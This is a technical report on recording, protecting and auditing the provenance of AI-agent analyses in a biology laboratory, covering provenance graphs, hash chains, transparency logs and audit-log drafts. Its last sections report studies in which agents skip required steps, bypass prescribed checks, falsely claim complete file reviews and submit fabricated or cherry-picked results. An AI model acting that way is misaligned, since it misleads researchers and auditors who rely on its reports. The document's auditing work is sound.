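A plan is an entity, so it can have a history too. The graph can show that version 1.3 derives from version 1.2, who wrote the change and which test results the approver saw. Research on workflows has long separated the planned steps from the steps that ran. *LLM Agents for Interactive Workflow Provenance* (Souza, Gueroudji and colleagues, 2025) uses the usual terms, prospective provenance for the plan and retrospective provenance for the execution. A plan link records prospective provenance. The agent could load version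 1.3 as its plan and still test every cell separately, so the harness also needs to record "used" links for the files the agent opened or ran.

### Two queries

To find what produced the mouse figure, drug-response.png, a program looks up the activity that generated it. It then finds that activity's inputs, the activities that generated those inputs, and so on until no recorded links remain. The search returns the results table, both data files, the script, the model call and the instructions from version 1.2. It stops at counts.h5ad because nobody recorded how the laboratory turned the raw measurements into counts.

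The head of the laboratory has a harder question: which results used version 1.2 after somebody found it faulty? Suppose the laboratory noted the fault on 12 May and has records of five runs:

| Date | Skill folder | What ran | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 April | 66ff, version 1.2 | compare.py (44dd) | Poster figure |
| 17 June | 66ff, version 1.2 | compare.py (44dd) | Mouse figure and results table |
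| 20 June | None | New code that read the table of 17 June | Report to a funder |
| 24 June | 88cd, labelled 1.3 | compare.py (44dd) | Second figure |
| 25 June | 77ab, version 1.3 | compare.py (55ee) | Third figure |

A search of the manifests for "version 1.2" after 12 May finds only the run of 17 June. It misses the funder's report, which used no skill but copied its numbers from the faulty table. It also misses the run of 24 June, which used the old script after someone had put it in a folder labelled 1.3.

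A search of the graph that starts from the script's digest finds all three. In SPARQL, the W3C's query language for graphs of this kind, the central line would be

```
?result (prov:wasGeneratedBy / prov:used)+ <sha256:44dd>
```

The plus sign means "one or more times", so the query finds results however many steps they are from the script. A second search should start from the old SKILL.md, in case an agent read it and wrote its own code. That search works if the harness recorded the new code as a product of the model call.

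The date condition identifies the runs that should never have happened, which helps in finding out why the server still had version 1.2. But the list of results to correct should have no date condition, because the poster figure from April has the same statistical error.

A search in this direction can return results that the fault didn't affect. In the printing workflow each decision feeds into the next, so a faulty decision at layer 2 of a 1,000-layer part would mark the 998 layers after it as possibly affected. The search would also return the funder's report, which may have taken only the number of cells from the table, and that number was right. Somebody has to read each listed result before correcting it.

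### Asking in ordinary language

Few biologists write database queries in languages such as SPARQL. In their work on interactive queries, Souza and colleagues had a language model translate a scientist's question into code that searches the provenance records. They tested five models on an artificial workflow, using 20 questions for which they had written correct answers. Two of the models, GPT and Claude, also scored each answer from 0 to 1, including their own.

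With GPT-4, the average score was 0.06 when the model had only basic instructions and 0.97 when it also had examples, a description of the data fields, sample values and a list of rules for writing queries. The rules mattered most. Adding them to the examples gave 0.92, whereas adding field descriptions instead gave 0.56. GPT also judged these answers, and it gave higher scores than Claude, whose average for GPT's answers under the full instructions was 0.91.

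The researchers then ran a chemistry workflow on the Frontier supercomputer, and a scientist asked the system ten questions about it. Eight of the answers were at least partly right. When asked how many atoms the original molecule had, the system also counted the atoms in all the fragments and answered 81 instead of 9. A chemist would notice that error at once, but could easily miss that a list of affected figures had left one out.

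The 20 questions covered recent runs held in memory, and Souza and colleagues leave searches across many links to future work. Both mouse queries require such searches. If a laboratory needs these two queries repeatedly, a programmer can write them once and test them on runs with known answers, so that researchers only fill in the file name.

### From a trace to a graph

An exported trace links each span only to the operation that started it, so it isn't a provenance graph. The trace of the mouse run shows that the agent ran compare.py and later drew a figure, but it doesn't show that the drawing step read the table compare.py had written.

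A program that converts traces into graphs has to add these links. If one tool call returns a value and the next takes it as an argument, the two spans can be enough to establish the link. Flowcept's marked functions work this way because their inputs and outputs are explicit. Shell commands are harder to link because the harness receives the command, such as "python compare.py", and whatever the script prints, but the script reads and writes files that appear in neither.

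The harness can find new and changed files by computing digests of all files in the working folder before and after each command. This doesn't show which files the command only read, and if two subagents work in the folder at once, a new file could have come from either. Monitoring the file system gives better evidence, and Flowcept has an adapter for this. The simplest solution is to have compare.py record the files it opens and their digests.

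The extra work helps mainly with the second query. A person can usually work out where one figure came from by reading a trace patiently, but is unlikely to do this for every figure the laboratory has made since April.

### Packaging a run for other people

A referee at another university can do little with a graph in the laboratory's database. RO-Crate is a format for sharing research files together with their description. A crate is a folder containing a file called ro-crate-metadata.json, which lists the contents and describes how they are related. Workflow Run RO-Crate extends the format to software runs. According to Alnasir, it packages a run's provenance with the inputs, outputs and code, and several workflow systems support it.

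The format has three levels of detail. The simplest describes individual runs of programs, with their inputs and outputs. The other two also describe a workflow, which is a predefined list of steps that software carries out. The most detailed level also includes a record of each step. An agent that chooses each step as it goes has no such list, so the simplest level is the natural choice for the mouse run.

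The crate for that run would contain the figure, the results table, mice.csv, the manifest, the approval record and the complete skill folder. If counts.h5ad is too large to send, the description can give its address and digest instead. The laboratory would have to decide for itself how to describe the skill and the approval. A referee's software could then open the crate and list both, but it would not check that they have the same digest.

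### The record in Claude Science

Claude Science attaches its record to each version of an artifact, its term for a file that the agent saves into a project. Anthropic describes a version as a save that nobody can change afterwards, so saving the figure again adds a new version. Links in the conversation lead to the version that existed when the agent posted them, so a researcher who clicks the link from 17 June gets that day's figure, even if the agent has since redrawn it.

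Most of the five items stored with a version have a counterpart in PROV. The messages contain prompts and responses. The commands in the execution log are activities, and the script and the software environment are entities. The reviewer agent's findings come from a later activity.

Anthropic's glossary defines the log as the part of a session's code that produced one version of one artifact. If the script differs from the log, users should trust the log. But the log may omit a test that the agent ran first and then dropped. The session's notebook holds all the code with its output, so an auditor who suspects that the agent tried several tests should read the notebook as well.

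The agent may propose a plan before a long piece of work. Once the researcher approves it, the steps appear in the conversation, where the app marks them as complete. But the messages stored with a figure are only those from around the time the figure was saved, so they may not include a plan approved hours earlier.

None of the five items, as Anthropic describes them, names the version of a skill or the model. Newer functions only partly fill the gap:

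- By November 2026 the menu for an artifact had an "Export Metadata" option, which was not in the menu at the launch in June. Anthropic's page on artifacts doesn't describe what the exported file contains. A laboratory can export the metadata of one figure and look for the skill.
- "Export session" saves a file for technical support and troubleshooting, and another copy of the app can't load it.
- Organisations on Enterprise plans can get transcripts of their members' sessions through Anthropic's Compliance API, an interface for legal and compliance reviews. According to Anthropic's *How Claude Science works with your data*, this coverage is in beta.

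The transcripts are the most useful of the three. The example in Anthropic's *Retrieve session transcripts* gives the model's name with each response. A skill's text appears if the app sent it as part of a message, but it can't be distinguished from what the user typed. A laboratory could roughly run the second query by searching all its transcripts for a sentence that occurs only in version 1.2.

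This search would have gaps. The transcripts leave out the system prompt and the tool descriptions, and by default they cut each tool input after 10,000 bytes. A conversation that continues across an app update can appear as two sessions. Anthropic also notes that a transcript shows what the user asked for and what the model returned, not what happened on the computer. Each transcript is linked to a session rather than a figure, so someone still has to match figures to transcripts by time and file name.

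A laboratory can get better evidence by changing its own skill so that compare.py computes and prints the digest of its folder. The digest then becomes part of the notebook's recorded output. The script can also write the digest into the results table and the figure's file properties. This helps a colleague who receives only a downloaded figure, because each computer keeps its own projects and the record isn't included in the file. The method fails if the agent reads the instructions but writes its own code, though the missing digest is at least a warning.

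Flowcept with PROV-AGENT has different strengths:

| | Claude Science | Flowcept with PROV-AGENT |
|---|---|---|
| What the record describes | One version of one saved file | Every recorded step, with links between steps |
| How it captures the steps | Automatically, inside the app | Through functions a developer has marked and services it monitors |
| "What produced this figure?" | Open the figure's record | Query the graph |
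| "What else used this file?" | Not among the five items | Query the graph |
| Skill version | Not among the five items | No class for it |
| Approval of the method | Only if it is in the saved messages | No class for it |

Claude Science requires no programming and is good enough for a referee checking one figure. The links between results matter more to a laboratory that has to correct or withdraw results, and the laboratory would have to build these links itself from the individual records.

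### Why a reason is harder to record than an action

The harness can log each command it runs, along with the time and output, without relying on the model. The model's decision to choose that command produces no similar event to log, because the model receives a long input and returns a command, and the alternatives never run.

Alnasir would record the model's version, its input, how earlier steps prepared that input, the decision rule and any estimate of the model's confidence. These details are fairly easy to save for a conventional classifier. If a classifier sorts the mouse cells into types and the analysis keeps every cell with a probability above 0.5, the recorded probability and threshold fully explain why the analysis kept a cell at 0.51. PROV-AGENT, which Alnasir notes is mainly for agents built on large general-purpose models, would need other classes to describe such a classifier,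 because the classifier has no prompts.

A language model that chooses a statistical method has no separate threshold to save. Souza and colleagues demonstrate five queries, including one for the reasoning behind an agent's decision, which returns the options, their scores and the model's response. The response shows what the model wrote, but it may omit the part of the input that determined the choice, or give a reason that had no influence. Some models also produce reasoning text before they answer, but Anthropic's transcripts never include it, and that text could be incomplete in the same way.

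Suppose in another run the agent left out mouse 5. The log contains the line of code that removed it, but that line would be the same whether the agent relied on a fact saved in the app's memory, a sentence in the skill or the model's general knowledge.

A laboratory that has saved the complete input can test these explanations. It sends the same input to the same model 20 times, then another 20 times without the saved fact. If the model leaves out the mouse 18 times with the fact and twice without it, the fact very probably caused the difference. This tests the model's general behaviour, so it can't prove what happened in the original call. The test also becomes impossible once the provider withdraws that version of the model.

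A simpler precaution is to make the agent write down its reason before it acts. The harness could require a short entry with the options, the choice and the sentence of the skill that supports the choice. A program can check that the sentence exists in the version of the skill the agent loaded, and the timestamp shows that the agent wrote the entry before it saw the result. The entry is still the model's own account, so the graph should represent it as an entity attributed to the AI agent, separate from the harness's log of what ran.

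## Protecting the record from alteration and loss

The manifest, the execution log and the approval record are ordinary files, and anyone with access can edit them. Suppose a researcher learns in July that the June run used version 1.2 of compare-groups. The researcher could make the run look approved by changing 66ff to 77ab in the manifest, which takes a few seconds. A laboratory can also lose its records by accident, when somebody deletes an old project or replaces a laptop. Cryptography can reveal an alteration, but the laboratory needs a second copy of its records to protect against loss.

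### A hash chain

A digest of the log reveals a later edit if someone saved the digest beforehand. But the log grows with every command, so the harness needs a new digest after each entry. In a hash chain, each digest covers the new entry and the previous digest:

h(i) = H(h(i−1), x(i)),

where x(i) is entry number i and H is a hash function such as SHA-256. The latest digest therefore depends on all the entries so far and on their order. Git's commits form a chain of this kind.

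A toy version, which is insecure, is small enough to check by hand:

h(i) = (31 × h(i−1) + x(i)) mod 97,

where "mod 97" means the remainder after division by 97. The chain starts from h(0) = 7, and the first entry is 12. Since 31 × 7 + 12 = 229, and 229 leaves a remainder of 35, the first digest is 35. The table continues the calculation and repeats it with the second entry changed from 45 to 46.

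| i | Original entry | Digest | Altered entry | Digest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 35 | 12 | 35 |
| 2 | 45 | 63 | 46 | 64 |
| 3 | 8 | 21 | 8 | 52 |

The third entry is 8 in both cases, but its digest changes because it depends on the second digest. Someone who saved the number 21 can tell that the altered log is not the original.

The toy is insecure because a forger can easily calculate a second change that hides the first. After changing 45 to 46, the forger changes the last entry from 8 to 74, and the final digest is 21 again. Nobody knows a practical way to do this with SHA-256.

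### What the keeper of the log can still do

The person who keeps the log can change 45 to 46 without breaking the hash function, by recomputing the later digests and discarding the old ones. The new chain (35, 64, 52) passes every check because it is the correct chain for the altered entries. The same person can also cut off the last entry, and the shorter chain is still valid.

*SCITT AI Agent Execution* (Emirdag, 2026) argues that an audit log controlled by the agent's operator is not enough for regulators, courts or insurers. At least one digest has to be stored where whoever keeps the log can't change it. A small laboratory can do this by emailing the final digest of each run to a colleague at another institution.

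Signatures help protect a record from alteration if whoever keeps it doesn't have the signing key. A harness on the researcher's laptop can sign each entry, but if the key is on the same laptop, the researcher can alter entries and sign them again. *AGTP-LOG* (Hood, 2026) proposes a design in which the log's operator signs the entries and the agent has no access to the key. This prevents the agent from forging its own record, although the operator still could.

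An outside timestamp removes some of that power from the operator. The laboratory sends a digest to a timestamp authority, which adds the time and signs both without seeing the log. If the laboratory gets a timestamp for the final digest on 17 June, nobody can get one with that date for a log rewritten in July. But the timestamp proves only that this version existed by 17 June. A researcher could prepare two manifests that day, one with 66ff and one with 77ab, get timestamps for both and later show the auditor only the one that suits them.

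### Merkle trees and public logs

A public log makes that trick harder, because an auditor who reads the whole log can find both manifests. Checking a single entry would be slow if it meant downloading everything, so such logs usually arrange their digests in a Merkle tree. Laurie, Messeri and Stradling, in *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0*, give an example with seven entries. Call the digests of the entries a, b, c, d, e, f and j. The log combines them in pairs until one digest, the root, remains:

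```
g = H(a, b)    h = H(c, d)    i = H(e, f)
k = H(g, h)    l = H(i, j)
root = H(k, l)
```

To prove that the fourth entry is in the log, the log's operator supplies the digests c, g and l. The auditor hashes the entry to get d, then computes h from c and d, k from g and h, and the root from k and l. If the result matches the published root, the entry is in the log. Entries and pairs of digests get different prefixes before hashing, so that nobody can pass off a pair of digests as an entry.

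This list of supplied digests is called an inclusion proof, and it grows by about one digest each time the log doubles. A log of a million entries needs a proof of about 20 digests (log₂ 1,000,000 ≈ 19.9), which is 640 bytes with SHA-256.

A second kind of proof, called a consistency proof, shows that the operator has only added entries to the log. Suppose an auditor saved k when it was the root of a log with four entries. The operator now supplies l, and the auditor checks that k and l together give the new root. If the operator had changed the second entry since then, this check would fail. For a log of a million entries, a consistency proof needs at most 21 digests.

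Laurie and colleagues designed their log for the certificates that identify websites, so that a site's owner can notice a wrongly issued certificate. They warn that a dishonest log operator can show different histories to different people. Each history would pass its own checks, and people would notice the difference only if they compared the roots they received.

*An Architecture for Trustworthy and Transparent Digital Supply Chains*, by Birkholz, Delignat-Lavaud and colleagues, extends the idea to signed statements about any kind of file. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards, published it as a proposed standard in June 2026. An issuer signs a statement and sends it to a transparency service. The service checks the statement against its admission rules, adds it to an append-only log and returns a receipt that anyone can verify offline. Microsoft documents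 a service that works this way.

Birkholz and colleagues include release approvals among the statements that can be registered, so the head of the laboratory could register the approval of folder 77ab in May. If the laboratory also registered the June run, an auditor could confirm from the order of the log that the approval came first. But the service's rules apply to the information attached to a statement, such as who issued it, and the statement itself may be encrypted. The service would therefore also accept an approval of version 1.2. Birkholz and colleagues write that transparency "does not prevent dishonest or compromised Issuers", though it makes them easier to hold to account.

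### The Agent Audit Trail draft

*Agent Audit Trail* (Sharif, 2026) proposes a common log format for AI agents, built on a hash chain. It is not an adopted standard. The IETF lists it as an individual submission with no place in its publication process, and the August 2026 version expires in February 2027 unless something replaces it. The "Standards Track" label on its first page only indicates the status Sharif hopes for.

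Every entry in the August version has twelve mandatory fields:

| Fields | Content |
|---|---|
| record_id, parent_record_id | Identifiers of this entry and the one before it |
| prev_hash | The digest of the previous entry |
| timestamp, session_id | When the event happened, and in which session |
| agent_id, agent_version | Which agent acted, and the version of its software |
| trust_level | How well the agent's identity has been verified, from L0 to L4 |
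| action_type, action_detail | One of seven kinds of event, such as a tool call, and its details |
| outcome | Success, failure, timeout, denied or escalated |
| record_phase | Whether the entry was written before, during or after the action |

Two programs can write the same entry with its fields in a different order, which would change the digest, so the draft requires a standard form of the text before hashing. Signatures and outside timestamps are optional. By Sharif's own measurements, signing adds about 2 milliseconds per entry and a timestamp takes 50 to 200 milliseconds. A laboratory could sign every entry of the 19-minute mouse run and get one timestamp at the end.

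Each session should end with a closing entry that contains the number of entries and a digest covering the chain. This would reveal if the log's last entries are missing, provided that someone has a copy of the closing digest. Sharif recommends storing the digest in a separate system.

The August version of the draft added the record_phase field because a log entry written afterwards can't prove that the harness blocked an action before it ran. When the harness denies an action or refers it to a person, it now has to write the entry first. But the recording software fills in this field itself, so it could write an entry late and label it "pre_execution". That would violate the draft, but checking the digests wouldn't reveal it.

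The draft has no field for a procedure, its version or its approval. Several fields come close:

- agent_version identifies the agent's software, not its skills.
- config_hash, which the first entry of a session should include, is a digest of the agent's configuration. The draft doesn't specify what the configuration has to cover, so the skill folder may or may not be part of it.
- tool_version identifies the definition of a tool.
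- policy_ref names the rule behind a decision. A laboratory could write "compare-groups 1.3" there, but that is a version string and not a digest.
- human_override records that a person stepped in during the run, which is different from approving the method in May.

Programs that process these logs should preserve unknown fields inside action_detail. A laboratory can therefore add the skill digest and a reference to the approval there, and other organisations' software would keep them even if it cannot interpret them.

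The draft also forbids storing raw inputs and outputs in the log. For the command "python compare.py", the entry would contain the tool's name and a digest of the command. An auditor could not learn from the log alone that the agent had tested 600 separate cells. The laboratory has to store the commands elsewhere and link them to the log by record_id. If it loses them, an auditor can tell from the log only that the agent ran some command.

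The IETF's *Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency, and Trust (scitt)* page lists 39 related drafts and standards, one of them about receipts for agent sessions. *An Architecture for Auditing Agent Delegation and Interactions* (Kühlewind and Birkholz, 2026) includes a record for each change in what an agent may do, for example when a user lets an agent that could only read a calendar write to it as well. Such a record would suit the permission prompts in the mouse run better than the approval of a statistical method. With so many competing proposals, a laboratory would do well to start with a simple chain of its own and convert it if one format becomes established.

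### Attestations from software development

Users of a program also want to know which source code it came from and who built it. Software developers usually provide this information in an attestation, a signed statement about a particular file. In the in-toto format, an attestation contains the file's name and digest, the type of claim and the claim itself. SLSA, a framework for securing software builds, defines a type of claim for build provenance, which covers the system that built the file, the settings and the inputs.

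| | Agent Audit Trail | in-toto | SLSA build provenance |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one record describes | One event in a session | One claim about one or more files | One build and the files it produced |
| Where the skill digest could go | An added field | The claim, or a step's input files | The list of inputs |
| Where the approval could go | An added field | A separate claim | A separate attestation |

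For the mouse figure, the harness would act as the build system, with the data files and the skill folder as inputs. An auditor could then see from one signed file that the figure depended on folder 66ff. The individual commands would still appear only in the execution log.

The in-toto specification also has something close to an approved procedure, called a layout. A project owner signs the layout, which lists the expected steps, who may carry out each one, and the files each step may use and produce. Each step leaves a signed record, and a program compares these records with the layout. Like the laboratory's approval, a layout has an expiry date.

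Layouts suit work whose steps are known in advance. For an agent, the laboratory could specify a few broad steps, such as adding up the counts, running the test and drawing the figure. The signed record of the first step would identify the input and output tables, but it would not show whether the agent had added up the counts for each mouse.

SLSA's lowest build level requires only that provenance exist. The next level requires a hosted build service to sign it, and the third requires the service to keep the signing key away from the build steps. An agent that can run arbitrary commands is much like a build step. If it can read the signing key, it can sign anything, so the key belongs on another machine or under another account.

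### What an intact log can leave out

A hash chain protects an entry only after it is written, so it would have preserved the misleading approval line in the June manifest, or a wrong model name in the "served" field.

The harness may also miss events. If compare.py starts a second program, for example, the harness may log only the first command. Kühlewind and Birkholz reduce this problem by having the user's software, the agent and each outside service keep separate records. The manifest of the mouse run lists 14 model responses and 2 calls to the gene-names connector. The provider's usage records and the connector's log should show the same counts, and a difference would point to a missing entry. This check does not cover local commands, which leave no outside record. Kühlewind and Birkholz acknowledge that their design fails if a service refuses to keep records or if all the parties collude.

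Attestation and transparency are two separate checks on a record. Attestation concerns whether the record is authentic, meaning which software produced it and in what configuration. Some computers have special hardware that can provide evidence of this. Transparency concerns whether the record existed when its owner claims it did. A record can pass both checks and still be false if the genuine harness that wrote it has a programming error.

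An entire run can be missing too. In Sharif's format, each session starts a new chain, so a researcher could run the mouse analysis ten times, delete nine logs and present the tenth, whose chain would be complete. A laboratory can expose such deletions by registering each run in an outside log when it starts, before anyone knows the result. The nine deleted runs would then appear as registrations without records. Kühlewind and Birkholz mention that a registration reveals that an interaction took place, even when it contains only a digest. They treat this as a privacy drawback, but it helps an auditor who wants to count the attempts.

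### Where the record is stored

Claude Science keeps its projects on the researcher's own computer, and what remains after a deletion depends on what the researcher deletes. According to Anthropic, the app works as follows:

| What happens | What is lost |
|---|---|
| A session ends | Files the agent did not save into the project, after a few hours |
| The researcher deletes a session | The session, but not its saved files or their provenance |
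| The researcher deletes a saved file | All versions of that file, permanently |
| The researcher deletes a project | All its sessions, saved files and project memory |

The first row applies to the mouse analysis, where the agent may treat the table of summed counts as a temporary file. This table has one row per mouse and is good evidence of how the agent combined the cells, so the skill should tell the agent to save it.

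Deleting the project would remove the figure and its whole record. A digest in a colleague's email would prove that a record had existed, but nobody could reconstruct the record from it. The app keeps each project in a folder under ~/.claude-science, which the laboratory can copy to a server every night. The laboratory should not rely on its administrators to recover a lost project, because Anthropic states that most of its data-handling controls don't apply to conversations stored on members' computers.

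Sharif suggests keeping one copy of a log in a searchable database for everyday use and another in an append-only store that a different person or organisation controls. Comparing the two copies every day or hour would reveal changes and losses. For a small laboratory, the university's archive could hold the second copy.

A laboratory can't rely on the model's provider to archive its prompts. How long a provider keeps them depends on the product, the plan and the contract, and some organisations have arrangements for the provider to keep none. The laboratory should find out which period applies to it and export what it needs well before that period ends.

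Anthropic's audit log records that someone shared a skill but not what the skill contained. If a student shared version 1.2 with a colleague and both later deleted it, nobody could tell which instructions the colleague had received. Skills published to the organisation's library are safer because they have a version history and stay there when the author leaves.

Sharif recommends keeping logs for at least 12 months if the law classes the system as high-risk, and for 6 months otherwise. The legal minimum may differ, and both periods are short for research, since a referee or auditor may ask about a figure years later. Storage space is rarely a reason to delete logs early. Sharif estimates that an agent producing 10,000 entries a day needs 3.6 to 7.2 gigabytes a year before compression. The data files and saved prompts will usually take up more space than the logs.

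### Confidential data

Prompts and tool results can contain patient data, unpublished findings or a drug name that a company wants to keep secret. Anthropic says that Claude Science, which is in beta, should not be used with protected health information, the US legal term for identifiable medical data.

For other confidential data, the laboratory can put only digests in the log and keep the content in a store with restricted access. An outside auditor can then check the chain without seeing the content, and the laboratory can disclose individual items if a question comes up. Kühlewind and Birkholz recommend the same for public logs, where many more people could otherwise see a prompt than its author intended.

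A digest hides its content only if the content is hard to guess. Sharif writes that nobody can reverse a digest to recover the data, which is a reasonable assumption for a long document but not for a six-digit patient number, because an ordinary computer can hash all million possibilities in about a second and find the match. The usual remedy is to add a long random value to the content before hashing and store the two together. If the laboratory later deletes both, nobody can test guesses against the remaining digest.

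European privacy law gives people a right to have their data erased in many circumstances, but removing an entry from the chain breaks the link to the next one. Sharif's solution is to replace the deleted entry with a tombstone that keeps the original identifier, time and digest. The next entry still refers to that digest, so a checking program can follow the chain past the deleted entry.

However, the chain covers the original entry but not the tombstone, which states the reason for the deletion. Someone could therefore remove an embarrassing command and call it a privacy request. A laboratory can guard against this by recording every deletion in a new entry at the end of the current chain, with the reason and a second person's signature.

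The draft also recommends identifying people by a role or pseudonym. This is sensible for a log that outsiders will read, but an approval record needs to identify a real person who can answer for the decision. The laboratory can use "approver-3" in the log and keep the list of names, with its own backup, in the restricted store. If that list were lost, nobody could tell who approved version 1.3.

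## Checking whether the agent followed the procedure

An agent can depart from its procedure even when the record of the run is complete and unaltered. Suppose that the laboratory repeats the mouse analysis in July. The server has version 1.3 of compare-groups, the folder digest matches the approval, and the log shows that the agent opened SKILL.md. But instead of running compare.py, the agent writes its own code, which tests 600 separate cells. The manifest still lists the right skill, so someone has to compare the log with the procedure to find the mistake.

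### Opening a skill and following it

*Skill-Use* (Han, Xu and colleagues, 2026) measured separately how often agents open the right skill and how much of it they then follow. The study gave eight models 177 tasks, each covered by one of 79 real skills, and ran every model in both Claude Code and Codex. In Codex, GPT-5.5 opened the right skill in 97% of runs but then met only 49% of its requirements. No model met more than 64% of the requirements after opening the right skill.

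These percentages leave out requirements that a strong model would meet without reading the skill, so agents probably completed a larger share of all the steps. Data science skills were among those agents followed best.

In some runs, the researchers included the full text of the skill in the model's input from the start. Models then recognised more often that the skill applied, but followed it hardly any better. A log of the exact instructions an agent received is therefore not enough to show that it followed them. *SIGIL* (2026), which scores how well agents adhere to skills, likewise does not count a requirement as met just because it was in the prompt.

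Han and colleagues found that agents completed less of a task when they followed a skill poorly than when they had no skills. They compared 779 runs in which the agent opened the skill with runs of the same model on the same task without any skills. They suggest that an agent that follows a skill poorly commits to the skill's tools or format but doesn't finish the work these require.

### Counting the completed steps

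The simplest measure of conformance is the number of required steps the agent completed, divided by the number that applied. Suppose version 1.3 has eight required steps:

| Required step | Evidence in the log | Completed in July? |
|---|---|---|
| Check that each mouse has one treatment | A comparison of mice.csv with the cell data | Yes |
| Remove damaged cells | The filter and its threshold | Yes |
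| Sort the cells into types | The method and the fixed seed | Yes |
| Add up the counts for each mouse | A table with six rows | No |
| Adjust for differences in total counts | The scaling factors | Yes |
| Compare treated with control | The test and its two groups | Yes |
| Correct for the number of genes tested | The correction and its result | Yes |
| Save the table and the figure | Two saved files | Yes |

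The agent completed seven of the eight steps, so the run's conformance is 87.5%. The result is still wrong because the agent skipped the step that makes the mouse the unit of analysis.

Giving important steps more weight doesn't solve this. Han and colleagues use a weighted score,

C = Σ wᵢφᵢ / Σ wᵢ,

where wᵢ is the weight of step i, and φᵢ is 1 if the agent completed it and 0 if it did not. If adding up the counts has a weight of 5 and every other step a weight of 1, the July run scores 7/12, or 58%. It would still pass a threshold of one half. Schabert and Peters (2026), in *One Step at a Time*, count a run as adherent if the agent called at least half of the expected tools. They chose this threshold to avoid penalising agents that had correctly taken a shorter branch of a procedure. It is reasonable for comparing models but too lenient for accepting a scientific result.

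A laboratory should therefore check critical steps separately. A step is critical if leaving it out could change the conclusion. The run passes only if the agent completed every critical step, and the percentage shows how many of the other steps it completed. Whoever writes the skill can mark the critical steps, so that approving the skill also approves the choice of critical steps.

Even a small chance of skipping each step adds up over a long procedure. If an agent follows each of ten steps with probability 0.98, independently of the others, it follows all ten with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 82%. To complete all ten in 95% of runs, it would have to follow each step about 99.5% of the time. Real omissions are probably not independent, because an agent whose input no longer contains the instructions may miss several steps at once. At the same rate of omissions per step, fewer runs would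 then have omissions, and more than 82% would be complete.

### Matching the log against the procedure

To automate this comparison, the laboratory has to write down what evidence would show that the agent completed each step, when the step applies, and what has to come before it. For example, a rule for mice with fewer than 20 cells should count only if the data include such a mouse. Conditions are common in skills. *SLBench* (2026) found 19,177 logical relations in 3,751 skills, or about five per skill, most of them constraints and preconditions.

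The names of the tools that ran are weak evidence that the agent followed the procedure. Schabert and Peters note that their measure does not account for the order of the calls, the settings used or whether the agent used the results. In the mouse study, an agent could produce the correct six-row table and then run the test on the original 600 cells. The checking program has to determine which table the test used, for example by comparing digests.

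The program should also search the commands that ran, not the agent's messages. Otherwise, it could treat the sentence "I added up the counts for each mouse" as evidence that the agent did so.

Some steps leave too little evidence to tell whether the agent followed them. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, examined 395 disputed claims and could not classify 56 because the records did not establish what had happened. A conformance check therefore needs a third result, "cannot tell", and a critical step with that result should not pass.

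### Tests of agents on written procedures

Two benchmarks from 2025 have almost the same name. *SOP-Bench* (Nandi, Datta and colleagues, 2025) covers ten kinds of industrial work, such as classifying dangerous goods, with procedures generated by a language model and checked by human experts. *SOPBench* (2025) covers services such as banks, libraries and healthcare. Newer studies test current agent software, and *SkillsBench* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2026) compares agents with and without skills.

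| Study | What it tested | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Nandi and colleagues | 1,811 tasks, two agent designs | 27% and 48% of tasks correct |
| *SOPBench* | Models from Llama 3.1 70B to GPT-4o | 31% to 69% of tasks correct |
| Li and colleagues | 87 tasks, 18 combinations of model and harness | 34% correct without skills, 51% with them |
| Han and colleagues | 177 tasks, eight models, two harnesses | 30% to 64% of requirements met after opening the skill |
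| Schabert and Peters | 15,475 trials, four open-weight models | 76% to 95% of trials used at least half the expected tools |

The 2025 scores are mainly of historical interest. Schabert and Peters report that Claude 4 Opus reached 72% on a later version of SOP-Bench. The newer but smaller Claude 4.5 Sonnet reached only 63%, so a laboratory can't assume that every new model will do better.

An auditor can't tell from a correct answer alone whether the agent followed the procedure. In one of Schabert and Peters's tasks, agents had to verify business customers. Depending on the model, 31% to 49% of the correct answers came from agents that had bypassed the prescribed checks.

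When the researchers rewrote the procedures with exact tool names, thresholds and words such as "MUST", the share of correct answers from DeepSeek V3.2 rose from 61% to 83%. But the share of correct answers reached without following the procedure also rose, from 0.3% to 5.1%, because the clearer text let the model infer some answers without calling the tools.

They then had a server give the agent one step at a time, releasing the next only after the agent had reported on the current one. The share of trials in which the agent used at least half the expected tools rose to 95–99%, and agents almost never reached a correct answer without following the procedure. However, the three larger models gave slightly fewer correct answers overall, and costs were two to three times higher. When the researchers required every expected tool, two of the models did worse than before. They also warn that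 this method makes agents repeat any mistake in the procedure more consistently.

For the mouse analysis, such a server could withhold the instruction to run the test until it receives a table with one row per mouse. This would be more useful than accepting the agent's statement that the step was complete.

Skills help on average. In the tests by Li and colleagues, the largest gain was in natural science, where the average pass rate over 14 tasks rose from 42% to 71%. But when agents had to write their own skills first, they did 8 to 12 percentage points worse than with no skills. The tasks in SkillsBench have changed over time, and *Evolve Where It Matters* (2026) warns that scores from different versions are not directly comparable.

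Most of these models are no longer the strongest available. In *SkillBuffBench*, Dong, Wei and colleagues (2026) plan to test newer ones, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, on research tasks from materials science and biology. By November 2026, they had published the design but no results. They save the full log as well as the output, because the output alone can't show whether the agent found, read and followed a skill.

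### What agents report about their work

Most people will read the agent's final message rather than the log, and that message leaves out most of what the agent did. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) found that the reports from 5,115 sessions mentioned an average of 9.4% of the agent's actions. This is partly unavoidable, since the typical session had 59 actions and a report with four claims. But readers can easily overlook a missing step in such a short report.

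Some reports are also false. Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, asked 12 models to review sets of files that fit within each model's input. In 68% of the 1,140 runs, the agent did not read every file, even though reading one line of a file counted as reading it. In 80% of those runs, the agent claimed to have reviewed everything or did not disclose that it had skipped files. Claude Fable 5 was the most thorough reader, but it read every file in only 47 of its 100 runs.

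Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read everything. A statement such as "I checked all six mice" therefore needs evidence from the log.

The same problem occurs in ordinary work. Yang and colleagues examined 435 reports from real programming sessions and found at least one false or unsupported claim in 37% of them. In a separate set of 339 claims that agents had admitted were wrong, the most common problem was that agents overstated their success. In one case, an agent did change a program to create missing database tables and reported that the tables would now exist, but the new code discarded every instruction that would have created them.

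Alfaqeeh and colleagues cite MLR-Bench, a benchmark in which about 80% of the inspected cases contained fabricated or invalid experimental results. They also cite InnovationEval, in which research agents ran many nearly identical experiments, submitted the best result for each dataset and barely disclosed the selection. Every number in such a report can be real, so an auditor has to count the attempts as well as check the result.

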